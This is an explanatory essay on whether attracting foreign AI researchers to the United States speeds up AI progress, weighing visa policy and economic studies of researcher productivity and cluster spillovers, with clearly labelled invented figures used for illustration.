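# Does attracting AI researchers to the United States speed up AI capabilities?

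## The argument and its parts

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States came from other countries. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that immigrants founded or co-founded 60 per cent of the top American AI companies. Most politicians and executives who discuss this immigration treat it as an advantage to protect. But some people who worry about advanced AI argue that bringing top researchers to the United States makes AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, improve faster worldwide, and that slower improvement would be safer. A few have proposed excluding AI work from skilled-worker visas.

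Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A researcher gets more done in the United States than the same person would have done in their home country, which here means the country where they would work if they did not move.
2. Researchers who work near many others learn from them, so a newcomer also raises the output of colleagues. Economists call this agglomeration; people who write about AI more often speak of network effects.
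3. Founders can raise money more easily in the United States, so some newcomers start AI companies that would not otherwise exist.
4. The home country loses less from the departure than the United States gains.
5. The extra work pushes forward the frontier, that is, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time.
6. A faster frontier is more dangerous, because it leaves less time for safety research: work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm when they do not.

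The argument depends more on some of these claims than on others. It could still hold if newcomers founded no companies, because their laboratory work could support it. But it would almost entirely fail if extra researchers barely advanced the frontier, however productive each of them became.

Most of the steps also depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can watch the same researcher spend the same five years in both Bangalore and San Francisco. We can observe that places with many immigrants produce a lot of technology, but that is weak evidence. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes Silicon Valley as an outlier in both the scale of its innovation and its number of foreign-born professionals, but concedes that correlation is not causation. Ambitious people may go where the work is already good. Economists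 call this problem selection. People who move may already differ from those who stay, so a raw comparison of the two groups misleads.

### Why people disagree about faster progress

Many people think the argument's last step is backwards. If AI helps to find medicines, raise incomes and do dull work, every year of delay also harms people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for a strong version of this view in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Human Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration Is Key to America's Success*, the manifesto became a touchstone for some of the more intellectual supporters of Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. People who hold this view would treat evidence that immigration speeds up AI as a reason for more immigration.

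People who worry about faster AI progress can accept all of its benefits and still argue that learning to control powerful systems should come first. If the systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them, the harm could be permanent, whereas delayed benefits would still arrive. How much this matters depends partly on a guess about how likely a disaster is and whether a few more years would make it less likely, and partly on how much weight a person gives to future generations. Someone who counts only people alive today will see delay as the loss of lives that better medicine would have saved, while someone who counts everyone who might ever live will accept considerable delay for a small cut in the chance of a permanent loss.

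Others care less about the overall speed of AI progress than about who is ahead. They think a larger American lead over the next developer could allow more time for caution. This was the main argument in one of the earliest pieces to treat researchers' migration as a question of AI risk.

### One causal claim, two conclusions

*Strategic High Skill Immigration* appeared on a blog called The Consequentialist in December 2017, and later on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of AI. It argues for letting in more skilled immigrants, largely on the basis of arms races between states. The first objection it lists is that such immigration may speed up risky technology. According to this objection, when talented people gather in one place, they share information faster, intellectual progress speeds up, and unsafe technologies may advance faster than the means of defending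 against them.

The reply in the post is that safety ideas spread in the same way. People who work close together can share warnings and safeguards as easily as new methods, and can put disproportionate effort into defensive technology, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The post's evidence is that two leading developers, DeepMind and OpenAI, had safety teams and broad connections to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. It was unknown how other companies or countries would behave if they were in the lead.

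This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the objection settles the matter, but it gives little reason to be confident of the opposite, because it shows that an offset exists without estimating its size. Half of the evidence is also not about the United States, since DeepMind was based in London, as the post mentions while discussing a different objection. The post's conclusion still lists faster development of dangerous technologies among the best counter-arguments, and proposes responding by funding defensive technology and teaching safety engineering to the people doing the risky work.

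Another objection in the same list raises the opposite fear, that skilled immigration changes very little. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its scientists left for the United States, but American science did not noticeably accelerate. The post treats this as possibly good news. Research funding may have been the real constraint, in which case future arrivals would not speed up risky technologies either, or other parts of the economy may absorb skilled immigrants better than science does. Meanwhile, the departures probably slowed risky work in the former Soviet Union. If so, emigration from a rival could even reduce the total amount of risky work in the world, contrary to the worry that immigration speeds it up.

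Supporters of skilled immigration have long made the same causal claim. When the American government suspended a large work-visa programme in 2020, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the best-known teachers of AI, protested in a letter, *Why We Need H1-B Visas*, that people from many countries had been central to American innovation in AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, made a similar claim in a report that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes: "Highly skilled immigrants accelerate American innovation." This claim covers only American innovation, which could speed up while innovation elsewhere slowed by the same amount, leaving the world as a whole no further on.

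In June 2025, Ng argued that talented people who do not come to the United States will have less effect on global AI development if they work somewhere else. He made the argument in *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S.*, a letter in issue 306 of The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. American technology hubs such as Pittsburgh and Silicon Valley concentrate talent, he wrote, and people who can find each other easily collaborate and invent more. He argued that making it harder for them to find each other will slow innovation, and that new hubs will take time to become as advanced.

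People who want AI to slow down make nearly the same argument, but they add that AI is dangerous and regard the slowdown as a gain rather than a loss. Ng is an authority on how AI research gets done, but his letter contains only a general observation about cities and no measurements. If, as he says, new hubs take time to become as advanced, they can presumably catch up eventually, so scattering researchers would delay progress for some years without permanently slowing its pace. How long the new hubs take to catch up matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to delay AI by keeping researchers out of the United States.

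### How researchers enter the United States

Ng's own career follows the usual route. He was born in Britain, arrived as a teenager on a student visa, worked at Stanford under a scheme for recent graduates, then held a work visa, and stayed. Four kinds of permission matter for researchers:

- The F-1 is the main student visa, and it lets graduates work for a year afterwards, or for three years if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.
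- The H-1B is a temporary work visa for jobs that call for specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree; an employer must sponsor the applicant, and it lasts three years with a possible extension of three more.
- The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability" who can document sustained national or international acclaim, and Northwestern University's *Individuals with Extraordinary Ability or Achievement (O-1)* gives its length as three years at first, with extensions of a year at a time.
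- A green card gives the right to live and work in the country permanently, and one set of green cards goes to workers on the strength of their jobs or abilities.

The H-1B is the visa most people argue about. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026) explains that the law caps new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher, and that a lottery decides when there are too many applicants. For the 2026 fiscal year, employers entered 343,981 eligible registrations, and the government selected 120,141. Universities, nonprofits and government research organisations are exempt from the cap and the lottery. Employment-based green cards have a separate queue, because no country's citizens may receive more than 7 per cent of the total. Brookings puts that backlog at almost 1.2 million people, including workers'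 families, with more than half born in India.

These details affect how well the evidence applies to AI researchers. Much of what economists know about skilled immigrants comes from studies of the H-1B, because its lottery creates a natural experiment in which winners and losers differ mainly by luck. But the typical winner works for a large technology company (Amazon alone had over 13,000 H-1B approvals in the 2025 fiscal year), while the argument about AI mostly concerns a small number of exceptional researchers. Many of them could avoid the lottery by qualifying for an O-1 or working at an exempt university.

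The United States has recently moved towards letting fewer people in. In September 2025 the White House announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, with exceptions for renewals and for people already in the country on another visa. A federal judge struck the fee down in June 2026 after 20 states sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate charge of $103,265 on petitions that fall under the cap (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). According to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026), the administration renewed the original fee in September although the courts had blocked it. Student numbers are falling as well, and Brookings projects that the government issued 29 per cent fewer F-1 visas in 2025 than in 2024. If the argument is sound, these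 measures slow AI down, even if that is not their purpose.

### A sum for the speed-up

Writing the argument as a sum puts its gains and losses side by side. The sum is a bookkeeping device introduced here, not a result from the literature.

> Net change in world research effort = (output in the US − output at home) + (spillovers gained in the US − spillovers lost at home) + (work of extra companies formed − work displaced)

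> Change at the frontier = net change in world research effort × how far added effort moves the frontier

A spillover is the effect, good or bad, that one researcher's presence has on others' work. The table explains each term and gives it a value for one researcher over one year. The values are invented to show the arithmetic. One unit is what this researcher would produce in a year in their home country.

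| Term | What it counts | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the US | The researcher's own work after moving | 1.5 |
| Output at home | The work the same person would have done without moving | 1.0 |
| Spillovers gained in the US | Extra work by new colleagues who learn from the newcomer | 0.4 |
| Spillovers lost at home | Work that former colleagues no longer manage | 0.3 |
| Extra companies formed | Work at companies that would not otherwise exist | 0.2 |
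| Work displaced | Work that others would have done with the same jobs, staff, money or machines | 0.3 |

With these numbers, the move adds half a unit to the world's effort: 0.5 from the researcher, 0.1 from spillovers, and minus 0.1 from companies and displacement together. Counting everything the immigrant brought to America would give 2.1, more than four times as much, because that count doesn't subtract what would have happened anyway. But if displacement rises from 0.3 to 0.9, which could happen if the newcomer takes a post that an equally good local would have filled, the move slightly reduces the world's effort.

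Whether any of this matters depends on the percentage increase in effort multiplied by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the frontier's rate of advance that follows a 1 per cent change in effort. Suppose a thousand such researchers move and add 500 units of effort a year to a world total of 50,000, an increase of 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the frontier advances half a per cent faster. If the main bottleneck is compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas, the elasticity might be nearer 0.1 and the effect hard to notice.

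The terms can overlap, so adding them carelessly will count the same work twice. For example, a founder's own research belongs under output, and what her former colleagues learned from her belongs under spillovers. If some of those colleagues then join her company, their improved work could be counted again under companies. Published estimates increase this risk because few of them separate the terms. A count of all the patents in a city after immigrants arrive already includes inventions by the immigrants, their neighbours and the start-ups, so adding a separate figure for start-ups inflates the total. The sum also covers only one year. If Ng is right that new hubs eventually catch up, the gap between output in the United States and output at home should narrow as they do.

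### Why safety needs a second sum

Even if attracting researchers speeds up frontier capabilities, the effect on safety also depends on how much it speeds up safety research. Estimating that requires working through the same terms again, and their values may well differ because safety research has different people, employers and funders. Some work counts in both estimates. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful as a product.

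Whether safeguards arrive in time therefore depends on how much a policy speeds them up relative to dangerous capabilities. Suppose dangerous capabilities are ten years away and adequate safeguards eleven, and a policy shortens the wait for capabilities by a tenth, to 9 years. If it also shortens the wait for safeguards by a tenth, they arrive after 9.9 years, still late but by slightly less. If it shortens that wait by a fifth, they arrive after 8.8 years, in time. If it shortens it by only a twentieth, they arrive after almost 10.5 years, and the gap between capabilities and safeguards grows by nearly half.

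This is why the 2017 reply, that safety ideas spread faster too, cannot settle the matter without numbers. It also leaves out protections that come from legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations. Admitting more computer scientists does little to speed these up. If the missing safeguard is a treaty that will take eleven years regardless of AI research, then bringing dangerous capabilities forward from year ten to year nine doubles the time without protection. Immigration restrictions could also slow AI down and still leave the world worse prepared for it, if they kept out a larger share of the people working on safety than of capability researchers.

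## Whether the same researcher achieves more in the United States

Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Zagheni (2026) report in *Internationally mobile researchers contribute to scientific production far beyond their share* that people who have worked in more than one country produce a large part of the world's science. But the first term of the sum is how much a place changes one person's output, and selection in who moves can make that effect look much larger than it is.

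Comparing researchers who moved to the United States with those who stayed behind overstates the effect of moving if American universities hire people who were already more productive. Suppose ten researchers finish their doctorates in the same country. Two would write four papers a year anywhere, and the other eight would write two each. If American universities hire the first two, the researchers in the United States will write twice as many papers per person as the others, even if moving has no effect on output. If the American jobs raise output by a quarter, the two movers will write five papers a year each, 2.5 times as many as those who stayed. That ratio is the true effect, 1.25, multiplied by the twofold advantage the movers already had.

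Economists have tried two ways to separate the effect of moving from the talent researchers already had. One team measured talent before anyone moved, and another studied scientists whose visas forced them to leave.

### Olympiad medallists

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students from around the world attempt the same problems. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) covers about 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000, using web searches to find where each was working in 2016. It counts anyone working outside the country they had represented as a migrant. It measures output by mathematics papers, weighted by citations, and by whether the medallist ever spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a considerable honour. It adjusts for Olympiad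 score, country and year of competition, so in effect it compares people from the same country who did equally well in the contest as teenagers.

The table converts their estimates into multiples of the output of stayers, the medallists who remained in their home country. The column for academics alone comes from slides by Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*.

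| Where the medallist worked | Citation-weighted papers (stayers = 1) | The same, academic mathematicians only | Chance of speaking at the Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| United States | 5.2 | 3.8 | 6.0% |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Other countries | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8% |

The working paper describes the American figure as "four times more productive" because it is reporting the increase over stayers. An increase of 420 per cent means 5.2 times as productive.

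In the working paper's estimates, medallists who migrated to the United States had 1.6 to 1.9 times the citation-weighted output of those who migrated elsewhere. They were also three or four times as likely to speak at the Congress, but so few medallists ever do that this ratio is very uncertain. These comparisons are the relevant ones for a researcher who would otherwise go to Britain or Canada. The abstracts of the working paper and the journal version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), say that migrants to the United States are up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries. That is the best-known version of the result, but the working paper's estimates don't support it. The six comes from comparing migrants to the United States with stayers. Working in America goes with an extra 5.2 percentage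 points in the chance of speaking at the Congress, on a base of 0.8 percent. The body of the working paper describes this comparison correctly, as does an IMF article about the research.

Matching on scores removes much of the head start. An Olympiad gold medallist is fifty times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, than other people with doctorates from the ten best departments, so scores clearly help predict mathematical achievement. But they don't measure ambition, family money or how much a person likes research. Of two medallists with the same score, one may apply to Princeton because she wants to be a mathematician, while the other stays at home and joins a bank. According to the slides, scores do miss such differences, but the differences would have to be very large to explain the whole effect. That seems right. If migrants would have produced twice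 as much as stayers anyway, the American multiple falls from 5.2 to 2.6. For the effect to disappear, they would have to have produced 5.2 times as much anyway. A difference that large is still possible, because only about a quarter of the medallists became academic mathematicians, and the people who wanted that career had the most reason to move.

Missing data are also a problem. The team could find a current job and location for only 55 per cent of the medallists, and counted the rest as still living in their home country. A medallist who gave up mathematics and left no trace online therefore counts as an unproductive stayer, even if he moved to the United States. The working paper notes that this understates how many people migrated. It probably also exaggerates how much migrants gained. Restricting the comparison to academic mathematicians, who are easy to find, avoids most of the problem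 and lowers the American multiple to 3.8. Among these academics, those who moved to Britain show no gain. That could mean the United States offers something Britain doesn't, or that American departments hired the strongest candidates.

### The estimate of 42 per cent

The working paper also estimates that global scientific output would rise by 42 per cent if everyone who dreamed of studying in the United States could do so. In a survey of 610 recent Olympiad participants, 67 per cent stayed in their home country for their first degree, 15 per cent went to the United States and 19 per cent went elsewhere. If everyone who dreamed of going to the United States went, those shares would be 48, 41 and 11 per cent. The paper sets the output of someone who stays at 1, that of a migrant to the United States at 4.2 and that of a migrant to another country at 2.2. Average output then rises from 1.72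 to 2.44, or by 42 per cent.

Those weights should be 5.2 and 3.2, for the reason given above, but correcting them only changes the answer to 44 per cent. The 54 per cent in the slides assumes that everyone goes to whichever country they prefer, and the journal version gives "up to 50 %".

"Global scientific output" here means the output of future cohorts of Olympiad participants, a very small part of science. The calculation treats the whole gap between migrants and stayers as an effect of moving, and leaves out both the jobs newcomers might take from others and what colleagues might learn from them. The gap was measured by where people worked at least sixteen years after their last Olympiad, but the calculation applies it to the choice of where to take a first degree. Halving both corrected weights, as a rough allowance for migrants having a twofold head start, still gives a gain of about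 26 per cent. The estimated effect therefore stays positive under fairly sceptical assumptions, at least for young people with this sort of talent.

Cost was a bigger obstacle than visas for participants from developing countries. Among them, 57 per cent said tuition or living costs were a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only 11 to 15 per cent of participants, from rich and developing countries alike, said the same of the immigration climate.

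### Scientists whose visas sent them home

The Fulbright programme brings foreign students to American universities on a visa that requires them to spend two years at home before they can return to work. *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2008) used this rule to help separate the effect of a place from the quality of the researchers there. It matched 223 Fulbright scholars who had earned science doctorates with 223 other foreign students who were free to stay. Each pair came from the same department at around the same time and, where possible, had the same adviser. After graduating, the Fulbright scholars spent 78 per cent of their years outside the United States, compared with 33 per cent for the others.

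Kahn and MacGarvie then estimated the effect of location using only the differences in location that could be predicted from the visa rule and the scholars' home countries, which leaves out most of the personal choice that causes the selection problem. In a country of median income per head, a scientist published 57 per cent fewer papers than in the United States, and those papers received roughly 80 per cent fewer citations. In a country richer than nine-tenths of the others, the shortfall in papers was 8 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016), the journal version, also finds a large penalty in poorer countries and none in the richest.

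The size of the penalty is less certain than its pattern. Across all countries, being abroad was associated with 30 per cent fewer papers on average before the correction for selection and 54 per cent fewer after it. Kahn and MacGarvie had expected the correction to shrink the gap, since better scientists presumably find it easier to stay. They thought the Fulbright scholars might have been slightly weaker to begin with and advised caution about the magnitudes.

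*The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, a later chapter by Kahn and MacGarvie (2012), enlarges the sample to 244 pairs and makes a simpler comparison between the Fulbright scholars and their matches, wherever either of them ended up. The table shows the gap in output by how rich the scholar's home country was.

| Home country's income per head | All papers | Papers as first author | Papers as last author | Papers in high-impact journals |
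|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −50% | −50% | −82% | −54% |
| 50th percentile | −34% | −28% | −59% | −45% |
| 75th percentile | −17% | −2% | −18% | −36% |
| 90th percentile | −5% | +17% | +21% | −31% |

Kahn and MacGarvie found that none of the gaps in the lower two rows were statistically significant. These figures probably understate the effect of leaving on a scientist, because the matched students also spent a third of their years abroad and some Fulbright scholars came back.

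Even for scholars from the richest countries, the best estimate in the last column is 31 per cent fewer papers in the better journals, so "no significant penalty" does not mean there is no penalty. The sample is so small that the true figure could be zero or much worse. In the 2008 analysis, scientists in rich countries also appeared less often as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory who raised the money, although that result was only marginally significant. For frontier AI, these measures matter more than the total number of papers, because frontier work is expensive and a few results matter far more than the rest.

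Paula Stephan, an economist who studies scientific careers, raised serious objections in *Comment on "The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation"* (2012). Stephan pointed out that the sample contained no Fulbright scholars from China, India, South Korea or Taiwan, the four largest sources of foreign doctoral students in America. Ninety of the 244 Fulbright scholars came from Mexico, compared with only nine of the scholars matched to them. Fulbrights were also not awarded at random. Some of the best students may refuse a scholarship that requires them to return home, though the committees do choose on merit. Stephan also suspected that professors put less effort into students who bring their own funding. In that case, some Fulbright scholars would have left America less well trained, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of that training to their location.

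These objections weaken the estimates more than they weaken the contrast between rich and poor countries. The Mexican scholars did about as well as other Fulbright scholars from countries of similar income on seven of eight measures. If professors neglected Fulbright scholars in general, those from rich countries should have fallen behind their matches too, but their total output was close to that of their matches.

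### What moving adds for people from rich and poor countries

If the Fulbright estimates are roughly right, moving to the United States increases a scientist's output much more when they come from a median-income country than from a very rich one. A scientist who would produce 1 unit of research in the United States would produce 0.43 in a median-income country and 0.92 in a very rich one. The move adds 0.57 units in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so bringing one scientist from a median-income country would add about as much research as bringing seven from very rich countries.

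The Olympiad study does not show the same contrast. The difference in gains from migrating between medallists from developing countries and those from rich countries was small and statistically insignificant. Migrants from rich countries still had 3.7 times the citation-weighted output of those who stayed. Mathematicians from rich countries may gain a lot from moving. Alternatively, those who leave a comfortable country for mathematics may be unusually devoted to it, and would have had most of their advantage even if they had stayed. The Fulbright design handles differences in motivation better, because the visa rule applied to scientists regardless of how devoted they were.

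Patent data suggest that inventors produce more after moving, even between rich places. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, studied inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. Their patenting rose by 33 per cent a year after they moved, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *A Galt's Gulch for Talent* (2025). Comparing the same inventors before and after a move removes fixed differences in talent, but people often move as their careers are taking off, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. For a researcher from a rich country, a gain of between zero and a third seems a reasonable guess.

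The gain is probably larger for people from poorer countries, though it may depend on when they move. The IMF article reports that Olympiad participants born in low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations than people from high-income countries with the same score. Ina Ganguli, one of the economists on the Olympiad study, attributes migrants' higher output to the resources and networks of mathematicians in America, according to CASW's *Will cuts in science funding and immigration crackdowns*, a report on her November 2025 talk.

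Established researchers may gain less. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) compared people who moved abroad with people in India at the same career stage who had been publishing at a similar rate. The movers' citations rose clearly, but most groups showed no lasting difference in the number of papers. The exception was researchers who had been publishing less than one paper a year, whose output rose most noticeably after a move to the United States or the European Union. This fits with the idea that a good laboratory matters most to researchers who have not yet had access to one. It also shows a weakness of citations as a measure, since moving to the United States may make researchers' work better known without increasing how much they produce.

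National income is only a rough guide to the working conditions a researcher leaves behind. Richer countries usually have better equipment, higher salaries and more able colleagues, but not always. China's income per head is well below western Europe's, yet it has large and well-funded AI laboratories. A Chinese AI researcher who stays in Beijing may therefore give up much less than the Fulbright figures for a middle-income country would suggest.

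### AI researchers and work inside companies

Mathematicians publish most of what they discover, but AI researchers in companies often don't. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed a group of leading Chinese AI researchers working in America and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Forty-one worked for companies, forty were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdocs. So for almost half of those 87, a list of publications could miss much of their work.

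Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US employment records. Those who moved from universities to industry published less and patented more. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, which covers 150,000 computer scientists, also finds that people who join the top technology firms publish less afterwards, and puts the loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year. Judged by publications, someone who left a university in Bangalore for a leading AI company in San Francisco might therefore seem to have become less productive. Patents capture some of the unpublished work, but not a training method that a company keeps secret or the engineering that keeps thousands of chips running together for months.

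Neither of these studies compares AI researchers in the United States with similar people abroad. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, using data on science and engineering graduates of American doctoral programmes from 1980 onwards. Between 20 and 30 per cent of those whose dissertations dealt with AI leave the country within 15 years. Across all fields, graduates who stayed for at least five years published only 2.5 per cent more in that time than those who left. Papers by those who stayed received 3.7 per cent more citations from other papers and 10.4 per cent more from patents, and were 16.7 per cent more likely to have a patent on the same discovery.

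Shvadron and colleagues think the people who stayed were probably better to begin with, which would make the true effect of location on the number of papers even smaller. But the average covers all fields and destinations, and some of the leavers spent part of those five years in America. The gap also widens as the measure gets closer to commercial use. If location causes part of this widening, counting papers will understate how much moving to the United States helps people who build products, as many AI researchers do.

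Pay could also be used to measure unpublished work. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by the economist Michael Clemens of Indian employees at a large multinational technology firm, in which those who won the H-1B lottery earned three times as much as those who lost. Because the lottery picks winners at random, the gap can't be explained by better workers being more likely to move. But it may reflect higher American wages more than higher output, because employers in a rich country pay more for the same work.

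An AI researcher's output also depends on compute, much more than a mathematician's does. Someone who moves from a university that has a few dozen chips to a company that has many thousands can run experiments that were impossible before, and studies of Fulbright scholars from the 1990s can't be used to measure how much this increases their output. But researchers don't always have to move to the United States to use that many chips. For example, a researcher at Google DeepMind's London office can use Google's computers from there.

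## How a concentration of researchers speeds up their work

Researchers can use chips in another country, but they learn some things from each other only by working in the same place. The second step of the argument is therefore that a newcomer to an American hub makes colleagues more productive. The newcomer gains too, but comparisons between people who moved and people who stayed already include that gain, because what a medallist learned at an American university contributed to the medallist's own papers. The gain to everyone else has to be estimated separately.

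### What people gain from working near each other

Much of what a good researcher knows never reaches a paper. A team that trains a large AI model learns which settings make the training collapse and which promising ideas came to nothing. It has little reason to write any of this up, but colleagues who work nearby can ask. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that where an industry gathers, the "mysteries of the trade" are "in the air". Moretti (2019), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, finds signs of this sharing in patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. Inventors who move to a larger cluster cite more patents, especially local ones. But a larger cluster also has more local patents to cite, so some of that increase would happen even if inventors shared nothing in conversation.

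A large cluster also makes it easier to match people to projects, which raises output even if researchers learn nothing from each other. An engineer who is unusually good at making thousands of chips exchange data quickly might be useful to dozens of employers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a city with one AI company, she works on whatever that company needs, which may not be her specialty.

People carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Many American employers use non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join a competitor for some months or years after leaving. California law makes these clauses void in almost all cases, so a researcher can move straight from one laboratory to its rival. She can't lawfully take documents or trade secrets, but she still remembers which approaches failed. In 2025, for example, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.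 In Britain, where courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, the same move could take much longer. California's rule also has a drawback for innovation, because an employer whose staff may soon work for a rival has less reason to train them or tell them everything.

A large cluster can also support specialised services, such as patent lawyers and recruiters who know which engineers have trained large models. Having these services nearby probably matters less for AI than for older industries, because AI companies can buy cloud computing and data labelling remotely. Moretti notes that high-tech clusters tend to have lawyers who help with patents, so inventors there might file more patents without inventing more. That would make patent counts a less reliable measure of how much clusters increase invention.

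### What a larger cluster adds

Economists have mostly measured these channels together, by asking whether people produce more when their cluster is larger. Moretti used American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors, the top tenth by number of patents. He defined a cluster as everyone inventing in one of five broad fields in one of 179 city regions in a given year. To remove fixed differences in talent, he compared the same inventor's output in years when their cluster was larger and smaller, either because the inventor had moved or because the cluster had changed size. He also adjusted for the inventor's employer and for anything that affected a whole city, or a whole field, in a particular year.

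The resulting elasticity is 0.066 in the working paper and 0.068 in the main table of the journal version, or about 0.07. Output per person is then proportional to cluster size raised to the power 0.07. For a cluster ten times larger:

> 10^0.07 ≈ 1.17, or about 17 per cent more output per person

Doubling the size of a cluster raises output per person by about 5 per cent. In 2007 the Bay Area had 866 times as many computing inventors as the median city, Gainesville in Florida, and even that difference would raise output per person by only about 60 per cent.

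Moretti also estimated that if every city had the same number of inventors in each field, the United States would have produced 11 per cent fewer patents in 2007, and 13 per cent fewer in computer science. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would each have produced 23 per cent less, while those in Memphis would have produced 23 per cent more.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed half of the city's inventors in 1996. Digital photography destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 Rochester's cluster of inventors had shrunk by about half relative to clusters elsewhere. Moretti followed inventors who had been in Rochester in 1996 but worked outside photography for companies other than Kodak. Their patenting fell by about 20 per cent relative to that of inventors in other cities. Since demand for their own products had not collapsed, the shrinking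 cluster is a plausible cause. But this is only one city, and the loss of its largest employer could have reduced their patenting in other ways.

The wider results have not held up well. Wiebe (2026), in a comment also titled *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, re-examined the two tests meant to show that cluster size causes the extra patents. One test tracked inventors before and after they moved, but the original version did not properly use the resulting change in cluster size. Wiebe's corrected version finds no effect, possibly because the data contain many misrecorded moves. The other test relied on companies growing or shrinking in other cities, but a coding error had produced wrong values for its central variable. After correction, the result was no longer statistically significant. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper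 in 2021, published the comment in July 2026.

In an appendix, Wiebe finds that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, perhaps because companies there file more patents for use in lawsuits. He also finds that the elasticity is close to zero in the smallest clusters and much higher in the largest. If that pattern is causal, spreading inventors evenly would reduce patents from top inventors by far more than Moretti estimated, up to 35 per cent, though the loss is smaller after adjusting for quality. The table shows how much the result depends on the choice of estimate.

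| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra output per person in a cluster ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Wiebe, corrected test using moves | No detectable effect | None detectable |
| Wiebe, Moretti's main method with cleaner data | 0.0588 | 14.5% |
| Moretti, main estimate | 0.0662 | 16.5% |
| Moretti, Rochester only | 0.134 to 0.249 | 36% to 77% |
| Wiebe, largest quarter of clusters | 0.143 to 0.219 | 39% to 66% |
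| Moretti, computer science only, with fewer controls | 0.194 | 56% |

In a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe lists ten problems with the paper and advises readers not to "update too much" on it. None is specific to the Rochester comparison, but one, an error in how the code assembled the data, affects everything in the paper. My guess is an elasticity of 0.07 for AI researchers in a large hub, but I would not be surprised by any value between zero and 0.2.

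The Olympiad study's multiples are far larger than any of these. Medallists in the United States produced 5.2 times as much as those who stayed at home. At an elasticity of 0.07, a cluster would have to be about 17 billion times larger to raise output per person that much, so most of the gap must come from something other than the number of researchers nearby. Moretti's estimate excludes whatever American cities have in common, such as research funding and national wages, because it compares those cities with each other. It also excludes the benefit of joining a better employer, because it holds the employer fixed. Moretti's inventors all had successful careers, whereas many medallists who stayed at home left mathematics and published nothing. Some of the Olympiad gap is presumably also due to selection.

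### What one newcomer adds

The elasticity also gives an estimate of the spillover from a single arrival. Adding one researcher to a cluster of 1,000 makes it 0.1 per cent larger, which at an elasticity of 0.07 raises each colleague's output by 0.007 per cent. Across 1,000 colleagues, that adds up to 7 per cent of one person's yearly output. The total is the same in a cluster of 100 or 10,000, because the effect on each colleague shrinks in proportion to the number of colleagues. If each colleague produces 1.5 units a year, the spillover is about 0.1 units, a quarter of the invented value used in the calculation.

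That figure is for an average newcomer, and an exceptional one may add more. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines how the sudden deaths of 112 leading life scientists, all still active, affected their co-authors. It matches each co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died. After a death, co-authors' output of papers, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The leading scientists had 47 co-authors on average, so the losses from one death add up to the work of two to four average co-authors.

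The co-authors' output seems to have fallen because they lost the star's ideas. Those whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12 per cent of their output, while co-authors of stars with connections to grant committees lost no more than others. Working at the same institution as the star made no difference either, though Azoulay and colleagues caution that universities may have compensated the people left behind, which would hide a local effect. Still, if collaboration matters more than proximity, a star who moves from Toronto to San Francisco can keep helping the same co-authors.

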